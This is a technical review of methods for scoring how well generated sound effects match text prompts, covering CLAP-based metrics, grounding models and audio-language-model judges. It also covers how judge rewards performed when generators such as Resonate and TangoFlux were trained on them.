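In Lin and colleagues' tests, ELSA beats plain CLAPScore only on Clotho. I think their CLAPScore figures are more accurate, because all five LAION checkpoints in the AQAScore tests also did much better on PAM and RELATE than Suzuki and colleagues' baseline. That baseline may have scored lower because Suzuki and colleagues converted all audio to 16,000 samples per second, which removes everything above 8,000 Hz, while LAION-CLAP expects 48,000 samples per second.

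ELSA's own experiments on Clotho also suggest that the encoder matters more than the splitting. With the Human-CLAP encoder, ELSA's correlation is 0.398, against 0.329 for the encoder's plain cosine similarity. With LAION-CLAP, the figures are 0.304 and 0.247. With Microsoft's CLAP, ELSA does slightly worse than plain cosine similarity (0.264 against 0.277). Replacing SAM Audio with the older AudioSep raised the correlation from 0.398 to 0.439, so a newer separator isn't always better.

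These correlations mostly test overall relevance, and ELSA could still be better at finding a single missing sound. But someone who only wants a score that tracks listeners' overall ratings has little reason to run a language model and a separator on every clip.

### Finding events without separating them

A grounding model avoids separation by marking when a phrase applies to the clip. *PicoAudio* (2024) uses one to score a generator that accepts exact times for each sound. The score is an F1, which combines how much of the requested time contains the sound with how much of the detected sound falls within the requested time. On single-event prompts, the results were:

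| Audio | F1 | Listeners' rating of timing (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference clips | 0.797 | 4.78 |
| PicoAudio | 0.783 | 4.58 |
| PicoAudio without timing input | 0.694 | 2.78 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 0.675 | 2.14 |

The F1 ranks the four in the same order as listeners do, but even the reference clips reach just 0.797. Once a generator gets close to that score, a higher F1 may mean the generator has adapted to the grounding model's mistakes. The grounding model can also count how often a sound occurs, which CLAP probably can't do well. Its count was off by 0.3 on average for reference clips and by 2.4 for AudioLDM 2.

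Training CLAP-style encoders on individual moments is another way to locate sounds. For TACOS, Primus and colleagues had 337 students mark when each sound occurs in 12,358 recordings and describe it in a sentence, which produced 47,748 timed captions. Training is similar to CLAP's, but the model has to pick the right description for each moment instead of each clip. To find a bark, one compares "a dog barks" with every moment and sees where the similarity rises. A scorer could use those rises to estimate when each sound starts, and so work out the order of the sounds without a separator.

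The wrong descriptions all come from other recordings, so when a clip contains both a dog barking and a car starting, the loss never directly penalizes matching the barking to "a car starts". An order score needs to distinguish the two. Using descriptions from the same clip as wrong ones would require care, because two descriptions can both be right when their sounds overlap.

Primus and colleagues tested the model on finding sounds from 50 categories in AudioSet. They scored detection with PSDS1, which requires fairly accurate start and end times. The model scored 18.0 when trained with timed captions and 12.4 when trained on whole-clip captions of the same recordings. A detector trained on AudioSet's own timed labels reached 54.3, so in 2025 this approach was still far from reliable.

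That gap has since closed, at least for common sounds. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained *FineLAP* on 2.1 million ordinary captioned clips and 201,000 with timed labels, including about 100,000 artificial mixtures. Their loss also trains the model on the moments when a sound in the clip is absent. FineLAP scored 0.474 on AudioSet's timed labels, slightly above the 0.465 of a detector with a fixed list of sounds. Without the moment-by-moment loss, its score fell to 0.191 on AudioSet and from 0.446 to zero on a set of artificial city soundscapes.

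FineLAP still has trouble with long recordings full of overlapping sounds, perhaps partly because it uses a single vector for each moment. If the vectors for "a dog barks" and "rain falls" are at right angles, the vector for a moment with both sounds can have a cosine of at most 0.71 with each when it matches them equally. A threshold set on isolated barks could then miss the same bark in the rain.

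The FineLAP paper lists rewards for generators as a possible use but doesn't test it. A related check in *TAC2* (2026) compares generated audio with the original recording, using one vector for every 40 milliseconds. This measures timing without any text, but it only works for prompts that come with a recording. It would also penalize a clip that follows the prompt but whose timing differs from the recording's. Asking an audio-language model about each event, as Kuan and colleagues do, requires neither a recording nor a separator.

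## Audio-language models as judges of generated sound

An audio-language model can answer questions about a clip, so a developer can use one as a judge without splitting the clip into separate sounds. Such a model usually combines an audio encoder with a language model. The encoder turns the clip's spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, each describing a fraction of a second, and a small network converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the sound and the question as one sequence.

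CLAP averages over time before it compares audio with text. A judge keeps the whole sequence of audio vectors, so while it processes the words "then a car starts" it can use vectors from the second half of the clip. It can therefore check the order of sounds, but only if it has learned to.

### Four ways to get a score

The language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Developers can convert these probabilities into a score in several ways, called readouts, and the choice of readout affects the results a lot.

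The simplest way to get a score from an audio-language model is to ask it for a rating. Kuan and colleagues gave models the 0-to-10 scale that RELATE's listeners used and had them write only a number, using greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token. If "8" is the most probable rating for two clips, with a probability of 0.5 for one and 0.9 for the other, both clips score 8 and the scores don't reflect the difference in probability.

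Another method is to have the model caption the clip, then compare the caption with the prompt. If the prompt describes a dog and a car but the caption is "a dog barks outdoors", the comparison doesn't show whether the car is missing from the clip or the model left it out of the caption.

AQAScore, the method Kuan and colleagues propose, uses the yes-probability. They ask whether the audio contains the sound events described by the prompt, and read off the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the answer:

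$$\mathrm{AQAScore} = \frac{e^{s_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{s_{\text{yes}}} + e^{s_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}})}}$$

With log-probabilities of −0.2 for "yes" and −1.7 for "no", the difference is 1.5 and the score is 1/(1 + 0.223), or 0.82. The model doesn't have to generate any text, which saves compute when there are many clips to score.

The score flattens out near 0 and 1. Raising the difference from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 4 to 6 raises the score only from 0.982 to 0.998. Using the difference itself as the score would rank clips the same way without shrinking the gaps between high-scoring clips.

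In the last method, the model reasons in writing before it gives a rating. This can help if the model describes the clip accurately. But the rating depends on what the model has written, so if the prompt asked for a car and the model wrongly writes that it hears one, the rating will probably be too high.

### AQAScore's agreement with listeners

Kuan and colleagues tested AQAScore on the RELATE, PAM and BATON ratings, without training it on any of them. The table compares it with CLAPScore and with direct prompting, where the model writes a rating, accepts or rejects a clip, or picks the better of two clips. The CLAP column shows the best of five LAION checkpoints for each row, which slightly favors CLAP.

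| Test | AQAScore, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Best CLAPScore | Direct prompting, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELATE, LCC | 0.544 | 0.448 | 0.435 |
| PAM, LCC | 0.518 | 0.472 | 0.450 |
| RELATE-Pair | 77.6% | 76.0% | 61.0% |
| BATON AUC, two sounds | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| BATON AUC, three sounds | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Baton-Pair, two sounds | 71.0% | 69.0% | 55.8% |
| Baton-Pair, three sounds | 67.8% | 61.9% | 54.3% |

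AQAScore has the best result in every row. On RELATE, it puts about 70% of pairs in the same order as listeners (estimated from Kendall's tau), compared with 65% for the best CLAP checkpoint.

AQAScore's advantage over CLAPScore is smaller when comparing clips for the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters most for a reward. For two-sound prompts, its AUC is 11 points higher than CLAPScore's, but its accuracy on same-prompt pairs is only 2 points higher. Much of the gain in AUC probably comes from comparing clips across prompts. On RELATE-Pair, AQAScore's 1.6-point lead amounts to about seven pairs out of 420, which could easily be chance. Its advantage is clearer on three-sound prompts, where it leads by 6 points.

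On BATON, direct prompting had the model accept or reject each clip, and a model that accepts almost everything gets an AUC of about 0.50. Direct prompting's AUC of 0.50 therefore doesn't show that the model has no information about these clips, since the probability it assigns to "yes" can still vary among the clips it accepts.

AQAScore is especially good at detecting when a caption names the wrong sound. In one part of the *BRACE* benchmark, a program replaced nouns in accurate captions with plausible alternatives. AQAScore scored the accurate caption higher 98.7% of the time on AudioCaps and 98.0% on Clotho, while the best CLAP results were 91.8% and 82.2%. It did worse than CLAP at choosing between a human caption and a machine-written one on AudioCaps (79.8% against 88.1%). Kuan and colleagues found that it gave higher scores to captions listing every event, while people often preferred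 a short summary. This bias toward detail may be less of a problem when AQAScore is used as a reward, because the prompt stays fixed while the clips vary.

The wording of the question has little effect on the best model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Its LCC on RELATE stayed between 0.529 and 0.558 across nine wordings. Some other models are less stable. When the 3B version was asked which of two captions was better, its accuracy on one set ranged from 56.5% to 85.0% depending on the phrasing. Music judges can be just as sensitive. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) found that for sound quality, the wording changed the results as much as the choice of judge did.

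### Order and attributes

Judges also do much better than ordinary CLAP models on CompA, where the clips and captions differ only in the order of events or in which source makes which sound. These are percentages, with AQAScore as the readout for every model except CompA-CLAP:

| Model | Order: text | Order: audio | Order: group | Attribute: text | Attribute: audio | Attribute: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
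| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 67.0 | 52.0 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 50.0 | 35.0 | 25.3 | 30.0 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.0 | 42.5 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 33.7 | 18.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, Think | 42.3 | 27.8 | 17.0 | 33.7 | 22.5 | 11.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, Chat | 24.0 | 28.0 | 14.0 | 17.9 | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| CompA-CLAP | 40.7 | 35.6 | 33.9 | 44.3 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| Chance | 19.7 | 19.7 | 12.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

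Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gets 52.0% on the audio score for order, the most relevant score for a reward, while no LAION-CLAP checkpoint gets more than 9.3%. But CompA-CLAP, which was specially trained on order, scores higher than the 3B judge, so using an audio-language model doesn't guarantee a better order score.

Attributes are still difficult for audio-language models. The best model's group score is 24.9%, not far above chance, while people reach 79.8%. A reward based on this model would give only weak guidance for a prompt like "a man laughs while a baby cries", because a clip of a laughing baby and a crying man might score just as well.

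The question may also be limiting the judges' performance. The judges are asked whether the audio contains the events in the text, so a model could reasonably answer "yes" when all the events are present but in the wrong order. A separate question about order would test more directly whether the judges can recognize it.

### The readout matters as much as the model

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B can look like a good judge or a nearly useless one, depending on how its score is read out. The table gives the LCC with listeners' relevance ratings for this model and Audio Flamingo 3. The last row is from tests by Lin and colleagues, and the other rows are from Kuan and colleagues.

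| Readout | Qwen, RELATE | Qwen, PAM | Flamingo, RELATE | Flamingo, PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-probability | 0.544 | 0.518 | 0.475 | 0.496 |
| Direct rating | 0.435 | 0.450 | 0.368 | 0.235 |
| Caption, then compare | 0.405 | 0.432 | 0.285 | 0.474 |
| Reason, then rate | 0.063 | 0.319 | 0.215 | 0.297 |

The yes-probability does best in every column. Comparisons within a single study are the most reliable, and in Kuan and colleagues' tests on RELATE, switching from a direct rating to the yes-probability raised the LCC by 0.109, slightly more than the 0.101 gained by replacing the 3B model with the 7B one.

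The drop to 0.063 is harder to interpret, because the two studies differ in more than the use of step-by-step reasoning. The clips and ratings seem comparable, since Lin and colleagues got an LCC of 0.437 for CLAPScore on RELATE, within the range of 0.369 to 0.448 for the checkpoints in the AQAScore tests. But the prompts differ more. Kuan and colleagues described five points on the scale and told the model to judge only what is clearly audible. Lin and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and a score from 1.00 to 5.00 with two decimals. They explained only the two ends of the scale and did not warn against guessing.

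Kuan and colleagues also asked for brief reasons along with the rating and saw no noticeable improvement, but they don't mention a collapse either, so reasoning alone probably doesn't account for the whole drop. The unfamiliar scale may be part of the problem. In the three relevance examples that Lin and colleagues print, Qwen2.5-Omni gave every clip 4.50, while listeners' averages were 2.0, 2.1 and 2.8. If it gives most clips the same high rating, its ratings aren't much use for ranking them.

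Direct ratings might also improve if a developer averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most probable one. This would keep some of the information that greedy decoding discards and make the comparison with the yes-probability fairer.

Some commercial models don't let users see the probability of a "yes" answer, so Kuan and colleagues had to use direct ratings for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached an LCC of 0.397 on RELATE. That is lower than the 7B Qwen model's result with either method, but it doesn't show how well Gemini would do if its yes-probability were available.

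### Chat tuning and calibration

Further training for conversation seems to make a model a worse judge. On RELATE, the yes-probability from the base version of Audio Flamingo 3 has an LCC of 0.475, compared with 0.300 for the chat version. Kuan and colleagues suggest that chat tuning damages calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. A chat model might put nearly all its probability on one answer even when the evidence for it is weak.

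This is a conjecture, and the results fit it only partly. If tuning pushed every probability towards 0 or 1 without changing the order of the clips, the rank correlation would stay the same, but it fell from 0.508 to 0.389. The chat version's direct ratings are also worse than the base version's (0.152 against 0.368), which suggests that tuning harmed more than the probabilities. A good result for the base version may not carry over to a tuned one, so developers should test the exact version they plan to use as a reward.

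### CoTTAGE

Training can teach an audio-language model to reason about sound and rate it well. Lin and colleagues introduced CoTTAGE, a judge built on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B that writes an explanation before giving a score. They trained it on 10,362 clips from RELATE and XACLE, which already had relevance ratings, and collected five quality ratings per clip so that the model could also judge sound quality.

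The human raters hadn't explained their ratings, so Lin and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the explanations. For each relevance example, they gave Gemini the clip, the prompt and the human score, and told it to write reasoning that led naturally to that score without revealing that it had been given the answer. They first trained CoTTAGE to reproduce these explanations and scores.

This keeps the explanations consistent with the ratings but doesn't guarantee that the explanations are true. If listeners gave a clip a low score for an unclear reason, Gemini might have falsely reported a missing sound to explain it.

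The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, with the judge itself as the model in training. For each clip, CoTTAGE writes eight explanations and scores. The method then compares each score with the scores for the other clips in the batch. If $s_k(x_i)$ is the k-th score for clip i, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a clip's eight scores, the judge's implied probability that clip i is better than clip j is

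$$p_k = \Phi\left(\frac{s_k(x_i) - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 + \epsilon}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target $p^*$ is 1 if listeners rated clip i higher, 0 if they rated it lower, and 0.5 for a tie. The reward for the comparison is

$$\sqrt{p^* p_k} + \sqrt{(1-p^*)(1-p_k)}$$

Suppose one score for clip i is 4.0, clip j's scores average 3.2, and the two variances add up to 0.64. The fraction is then 1 and $p_k$ is 0.84. The reward is 0.92 if listeners preferred clip i and 0.40 if they preferred clip j. If the variances add up to 2.56, $p_k$ falls to 0.69 and the two rewards become 0.83 and 0.56. Inconsistent scoring therefore lowers the reward for a correct judgment and raises it for a wrong one. CoTTAGE gets an additional reward of 1 for putting its output in the required format.

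The target treats a tiny difference in average ratings the same as a large one, so some training pairs must reflect little more than rater noise. Most pairs in a batch presumably also contain clips from two different prompts, so the judge may get better at telling easy prompts from hard ones without improving as much at comparing clips for the same prompt.

The LCCs with listeners' relevance ratings were:

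| Judge | XACLE | RELATE | PAM | Clotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTAGE | 0.685 | 0.594 | 0.657 | 0.607 |
| CoTTAGE before reinforcement learning | 0.601 | 0.519 | 0.606 | 0.536 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.551 | 0.471 | 0.473 | 0.548 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.399 | 0.256 | 0.373 | 0.438 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, reasoning first | 0.162 | 0.063 | 0.319 | 0.334 |
| CLAPScore | 0.472 | 0.437 | 0.493 | 0.396 |
| AQAScore, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | – | 0.544 | 0.518 | – |

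CoTTAGE outperforms Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that wrote its training explanations, on all four test sets. Gemini was given the human scores when it wrote those explanations but not when it was tested, so CoTTAGE could learn from information about listeners' ratings that Gemini lacked during the test. The gains on PAM and Clotho are encouraging because CoTTAGE wasn't trained on either.

Training raised the LCC on RELATE from 0.063 to 0.594, but the model learned less about sound than this gain suggests. The untrained model already reaches 0.544 when the yes-probability is used as the score, which is higher than CoTTAGE's result before reinforcement learning. CoTTAGE's lead over AQAScore is larger on PAM, at 0.139 in LCC but only 0.074 in SRCC. Part of the LCC lead may come from spreading its scores more evenly, which wouldn't help it pick the better of two clips.

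CoTTAGE's explanations help identify what is wrong with a generator. Three annotators compared them with the original Qwen model's explanations for 50 PAM clips and, excluding ties, preferred CoTTAGE's for relevance in 75.7% of comparisons. But writing a paragraph for every clip is slow if a training run has to score hundreds of thousands.

### When the judge repeats the prompt

Some examples from Lin and colleagues show how an untrained judge can go wrong. One prompt asks for a motor that speeds up, cuts out and slowly stops, but the clip contains only a steady hum. Qwen2.5-Omni described the motor as starting loudly, slowing down and stopping, and rated the clip 4.50, while listeners gave it 2.10. For a clip of ducks, the model's description included the wind and splashes from the prompt, though neither was in the clip. CoTTAGE described both clips correctly. These examples don't show how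 common such errors are.

The best evidence about when this happens comes from speech. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave six judges a recording and a text description with a deliberately wrong label. When the label named an emotion, five of the six judges identified the true emotion at most 10% of the time. When it named a language, four of the six still identified the true language 97% to 100% of the time. Those four could also identify the language almost perfectly from the audio alone, whereas none of the judges was that good at identifying emotions.

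The judges seem to rely on the text when they can't work out the answer from the sound. If the same is true of sound effects, a judge will be most likely to approve a clip with a missing sound when that sound would have been faint, unusual or hard to recognize.

Models that tend to answer "yes" can also report sounds that aren't there. In *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?*, Kuan and Lee (2024) mixed short sounds into recordings and asked models whether a particular sound was present. The right answer was "no" about half the time, but Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" to 92% of the questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the opposite bias and answered "yes" to only 4%.

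Newer models vary in how often they correctly reject absent sounds. In *SpotSound* (2026), Audio Flamingo 3 rejected 95% of them on one test and 92% on another, while Kimi-Audio rejected only 61% and 41%. *HalluAudio* (2026) reports consistent biases towards "yes" or "no" across speech, sound and music. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) tested four methods of reducing such errors and concludes that the problem is still open.

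A constant bias does less harm with the yes-probability than with a plain yes or no. If the wording of a prompt adds the same amount to $s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}}$ for every clip, it doesn't change which clip for that prompt scores highest. The ranking becomes unreliable when the audio barely affects the answer, because the differences between clips are then mostly noise.

A model can answer more accurately if it describes the clip before seeing the question. When Kuan and Lee had Qwen2-Audio do this, its accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on whether a sound was present, but only from 50% to 53% on the order of sounds. The model wrote its description without knowing which sound the question would name, so it couldn't copy the answer from the question. In the reasoning test by Lin and colleagues, the model could already see the prompt. A developer could combine the two approaches by asking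 for a description first, then showing the prompt and reading the yes-probability while the audio is still available.

Audio-language models also count sounds poorly, so they can't reliably reward clips for matching prompts such as "a dog barks three times". *UNICBench* (2026) reports large errors even when the correct count is a single digit, although most models count environmental sounds better than speech. In another example from Lin and colleagues, the prompt asks for a bug that chirps once and then repeatedly. The bug in the clip chirps continuously from the start, but Qwen2.5-Omni still gave the clip 4.50.

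### Comparing two clips at once

A developer can play two clips to a judge and ask which is better, instead of having it score each clip separately, but the answer may depend on which clip comes first. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on speech by presenting each pair in both orders. When the models compared the content of spoken answers, GPT-4o-Audio gave consistent verdicts for 89.8% of pairs and Gemini 1.5 Flash for 76.6%. When asked which of two recordings had faster speech, GPT-4o-Audio chose whichever one played second in both orders 49.2% of the time. The bias was stronger when the clips were closer in quality, which is a concern for training because the clips for a prompt may differ only slightly.

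Manakul and colleagues also found that when people rated two spoken answers equally, the model judges tended to choose the longer one. This tendency may not apply to sound effects, especially if all the clips have the same length.

Newer judges still have an order bias. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Omni favored the first clip on all five of its speech criteria. When Park and colleagues joined two clips into one recording, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position for every pair even after the clips were swapped. Gemini 3 Flash did this for 5% of pairs when one clip was clean and the other noisy, but for 42% when asked which speech sounded more natural. Audio Flamingo 3 did it for 10% of pairs on emotion and 100% on noise, so low order bias on one question is little evidence of low bias on another.

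Order bias could explain why direct comparison did badly in the AQAScore tests. If the better clip came first half the time, a judge that chose by position in 80% of pairs and got 75% of the others right would be 55% accurate (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75). Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored close to that on Baton-Pair, with 55.8% and 54.3%. The same model reached 71.0% and 67.8% when it scored each clip separately by its probability of answering "yes", a method that avoids order bias.

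For speech, Manakul and colleagues found comparisons more reliable than separate ratings, so separate scoring isn't always better. A developer who prefers comparisons can ask the judge about each pair in both orders and discard the pairs where the verdict changes, though this doubles the number of queries.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested general models on pairs of sound clips made by Tango. Excluding ties, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose the clip that people preferred 50.8% of the time, GPT-4o's audio version 53.3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 60.9%. The criteria varied from pair to pair, so these figures don't measure prompt adherence alone.

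Jin and colleagues then turned MiniCPM-o 2.6 into a reward model that gives each clip a numerical score, which raised accuracy from 54.8% to 66.4%. They trained it on preferences about text, images and video, but none about generated audio, and left the audio encoder unchanged. So the original encoder must already have captured useful information about these clips that the model's written verdicts didn't reflect.

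## Training generators on an audio-language model's judgments

A score that agrees with listeners on existing clips can still fail as a reward, as SCOREQ did for speech. Testing whether audio-language models make good rewards therefore requires training a generator on their judgments and having people listen to the result. Two groups did this for sound effects in 2026. Li and colleagues (*Resonate*) asked the judge one question about the whole prompt. Kuan, Kim and colleagues (*Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following*) asked about each event and then about their order.

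### Resonate and the yes-probability reward

Li and colleagues first trained Resonate, a generator with 470 million parameters, on about 3.7 million captioned clips, or 10,000 hours of audio. They then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps on captions from the AudioCaps training set. The generator made 24 clips for each caption, and the reward for each clip was Qwen2.5-Omni's yes-probability. Among the group sizes they tried, from 4 to 24 clips per caption, larger groups always worked better.

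At each generation step, training tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here A is the clip's advantage, and ρ is the probability of the step under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that made the clip. The last term penalizes drift from the pretrained model, with a weight β of 0.04. Each step adds Gaussian noise of a known size, so the penalty is just a scaled squared distance:

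$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,|\Delta t|}$$

where μ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the next steps that the current and pretrained models predict. Drifting twice as far costs four times as much. More noise makes drift cheaper. With their sampler, raising the noise level from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the penalty for the same change in the network's output by about 23%, which may be one reason they saw a risk of reward hacking at 0.9.

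They tested the generator on 1,500 prompts from TTA-Bench, many of which describe several events with a set timing. To reduce the risk of rewarding the judge's own mistakes, they computed the evaluation score with a newer model, Qwen3-Omni:

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-probability, Qwen3-Omni | 0.651 | 0.737 |
| CLAPScore, Microsoft CLAP | 0.458 | 0.476 |
| Predicted production quality | 5.92 | 6.06 |
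| Listeners' relevance (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.83 |
| Listeners' quality (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.86 |

Every measure improved, but the listening test was small. Ten experts rated what appear to be ten clips per system. That makes a hundred ratings per system, but ratings of the same clip tend to agree, so the precision of the comparison depends more on the number of clips. If the experts were as consistent as RELATE's listeners, the difference between two systems has a standard error of about 0.27 (somewhat less if both systems used the same prompts). The 0.46 gain in relevance is then less than two standard errors.

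Quality rose almost as much as relevance, which is also odd because the judge was asked only about content. The two are usually not closely related. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.34 between them in the RELATE and XACLE data. Training may have made sounds clearer because a judge recognizes clear sounds more confidently, and the rise in predicted quality is consistent with this. The experts may also have given clips they liked higher ratings on both questions.

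### CLAP and the judge as GRPO rewards

Li and colleagues repeated the GRPO run with CLAP as the reward. The CLAP run reached a yes-probability of 0.711, compared with 0.737 for the judge run, and its gain was about 70% of the judge run's. The CLAP run scored slightly higher on CLAPScore, at 0.479 against 0.476. The two runs had the same predicted production quality to two decimal places.

Each run scored best on the measure most like its own reward, and both gaps are small. The evaluation judge also uses the same question as the reward judge, which favors the judge run. Listeners didn't hear the CLAP run's output. I don't think this comparison alone shows that the judge is a better reward.

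The training method made a larger difference. DPO on a fixed set of pairs reached 0.676, well below GRPO with either reward. Ordinary fine-tuning on AudioCaps recordings reached 0.675 and lowered predicted production quality to 5.76, which Li and colleagues attribute to the dataset's noisy recordings. Running GRPO after this fine-tuning gave 0.728, slightly worse than GRPO alone.

The reward question doesn't cover the order of sounds, and none of the reported measures tests order separately, so it is unclear whether Resonate got better at putting sounds in sequence.

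### Separate checks for presence and order

Kuan, Kim and colleagues check presence and order separately. For a prompt with n events, let $e_i$ be 1 if the judge reports event i and 0 if it doesn't. The presence score is the share of events found:

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

The clip passes the presence check only if P = 1. The judge then gives the order of the events, and Kendall's tau (τ) measures how closely it matches the order in the prompt. A clip counts towards joint accuracy only if P = 1 and τ = 1, so a clip with even one swapped pair fails.

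They used these checks to build preference pairs for DPO. The preferred clip passes every check and the rejected clip fails one, so the pair differs in something the prompt asked for. The clips came from TangoFlux as it was before its CLAP-ranked training. The 60,000 training samples were made from AudioCaps captions with several events and from templates that state the order outright ("starts with", "shifts to", "ends with").

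The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni judged the training clips, and the 7-billion-parameter version did the evaluation. The larger model was the most accurate of the three tested on recordings with known events, followed by the smaller one and Audio Flamingo 3. All three did better on artificial sequences of separate sounds than on AudioCaps and CompA, which have overlapping sounds and background noise.

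Three annotators also checked 150 clips from several generators. The judge agreed with the annotators' majority on individual events 89.8% of the time and on their order 93.5% of the time.

The 89.8% figure is for single events, and errors add up over a prompt. If the errors were independent, the judge would be right about every event 81% of the time with two events, 72% with three and 65% with four. The order figure covers only clips in which all the events were judged present, and these are probably the clearest. Still, the judge's presence scores for whole clips had a correlation of 0.85 with the annotators' scores. The correlations with overall relevance ratings in the AQAScore tests were far lower, but it is harder to agree on how well a clip matches its prompt than on whether it contains a particular sound.

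### CLAP-ranked and judge-ranked pairs

Kuan, Kim and colleagues then ran the comparison that Resonate lacks. They used DPO to train the same starting model on pairs chosen in different ways. One version paired the clips with the highest and lowest CLAPScores. In another, the audio-language model only wrote a caption for each clip, and a text-embedding model compared the caption with the prompt.

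They tested the results on prompts that list two, three or four sounds in order, and on a new benchmark called S3Bench (Sound Scene Story Benchmark). For S3Bench, a language model wrote short narratives around two to four sounds. Order is the share of clips in exactly the right sequence, out of those with every event present. All values are percentages:

| Test | Measure | Before training | CLAP-ranked | Caption-ranked | Judge-ranked |
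|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two events | Joint | 72.0 | 76.7 | 74.6 | 85.5 |
| Three events | All present | 48.3 | 54.4 | 53.6 | 69.1 |
| Three events | Order | 67.9 | 68.6 | 70.7 | 79.6 |
| Three events | Joint | 32.8 | 37.3 | 37.9 | 55.0 |
| Four events | All present | 24.0 | 31.0 | 26.5 | 41.3 |
| Four events | Order | 31.7 | 32.9 | 35.9 | 44.6 |
| Four events | Joint | 7.6 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 18.4 |
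| S3Bench | All present | 43.7 | 51.7 | 49.4 | 59.2 |
| S3Bench | Order | 82.3 | 81.2 | 83.6 | 85.1 |
| S3Bench | Joint | 35.3 | 41.3 | 40.8 | 49.9 |

Judge-ranked pairs gave the best result in every row. With three events, joint accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 37.3% for CLAP-ranked pairs. The percentages are consistent with 1,000 prompts per set, and if that is the set size, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

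CLAP-ranked training improved event presence by 6 to 8 points on the harder tests. It barely changed scores for event order, which rose by about a point with three or four events and fell by a point on S3Bench. This is expected of a score that responds to which sounds are in a clip but hardly at all to their order.

More surprisingly, most of the judge's advantage over CLAP also came from presence. With three events, joint accuracy is the share of clips that contain all three, multiplied by the share of those clips that have them in the right order. Judge-ranked training beat CLAP-ranked training by a factor of 1.27 on presence and 1.16 on order, so presence accounts for about 60% of the gap on a log scale. A typical bark can make up for a missing car in CLAP's cosine similarity, but not in the judge's score, because the judge answers a separate question about the car.

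The caption-ranked version did about as well as CLAP, even though an audio-language model processed every clip. A one-sentence caption can easily leave out a quiet sound or the order of events. So the benefit seems to come from asking an audio-language model specific questions, not simply from using one.

That result is relevant to StepAudio 3 Gen, a generator of speech, music and sound effects whose GRPO reward also relies on captions. The *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* describes a language model that scores how well each caption fits the instruction from 0 to 100, and the reward uses the average of four such scores. Averaging makes the scores steadier but can't recover a sound that the caption left out. The developers generate clips in groups of 16 and discard any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.02, so that GRPO doesn't magnify negligible differences. A language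 model may compare captions better than embeddings do, but the report has no numerical results for sound effects, so it doesn't establish this.

### What listeners heard

Listeners confirmed the judge's advantage. Three people rated 50 clips from AudioCaps and S3Bench prompts on a five-point scale:

| Model | Relevance | Quality | CLAPScore (AudioCaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.39 | 3.38 | 0.365 |
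| CLAP-ranked pairs | 3.55 | 3.32 | 0.379 |
| Judge-ranked pairs | 4.28 | 3.39 | 0.375 |

The 0.73 gap in relevance between the two trained models is large even for such a small test, but the 0.16 gain from CLAP-ranked pairs could be due to chance. The CLAP-ranked model has a slightly higher CLAPScore, so a developer who relied on that metric would have picked the model with lower relevance.

This is much stronger evidence for judge rewards than the Resonate comparison, because people heard both versions and the quality ratings barely differ. But it applies to only one kind of judge reward, based on separate checks and used with DPO. No one seems to have run the same listening test with a single yes-probability as the reward.

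More training on CLAP rankings doesn't close the gap either. The released TangoFlux model, which had five rounds of CLAP-ranked training, reached 40.0% joint accuracy with three events and 45.4% on S3Bench. The model trained for one round on the judge's rankings reached 55.0% and 49.9%. Its training included prompts with explicit sequences, which probably helped, but the controlled CLAP version had the same prompts and did worse than the released model on both tests.

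Training on pairs from Audio-Alpaca, the Tango 2 dataset, gave 40.9% on three events, slightly better than training on CLAP-ranked pairs. Audio-Alpaca's altered captions provide information that CLAP's ranking lacks. Training on BATON's human labels gave 34.5%, but that dataset is much smaller.

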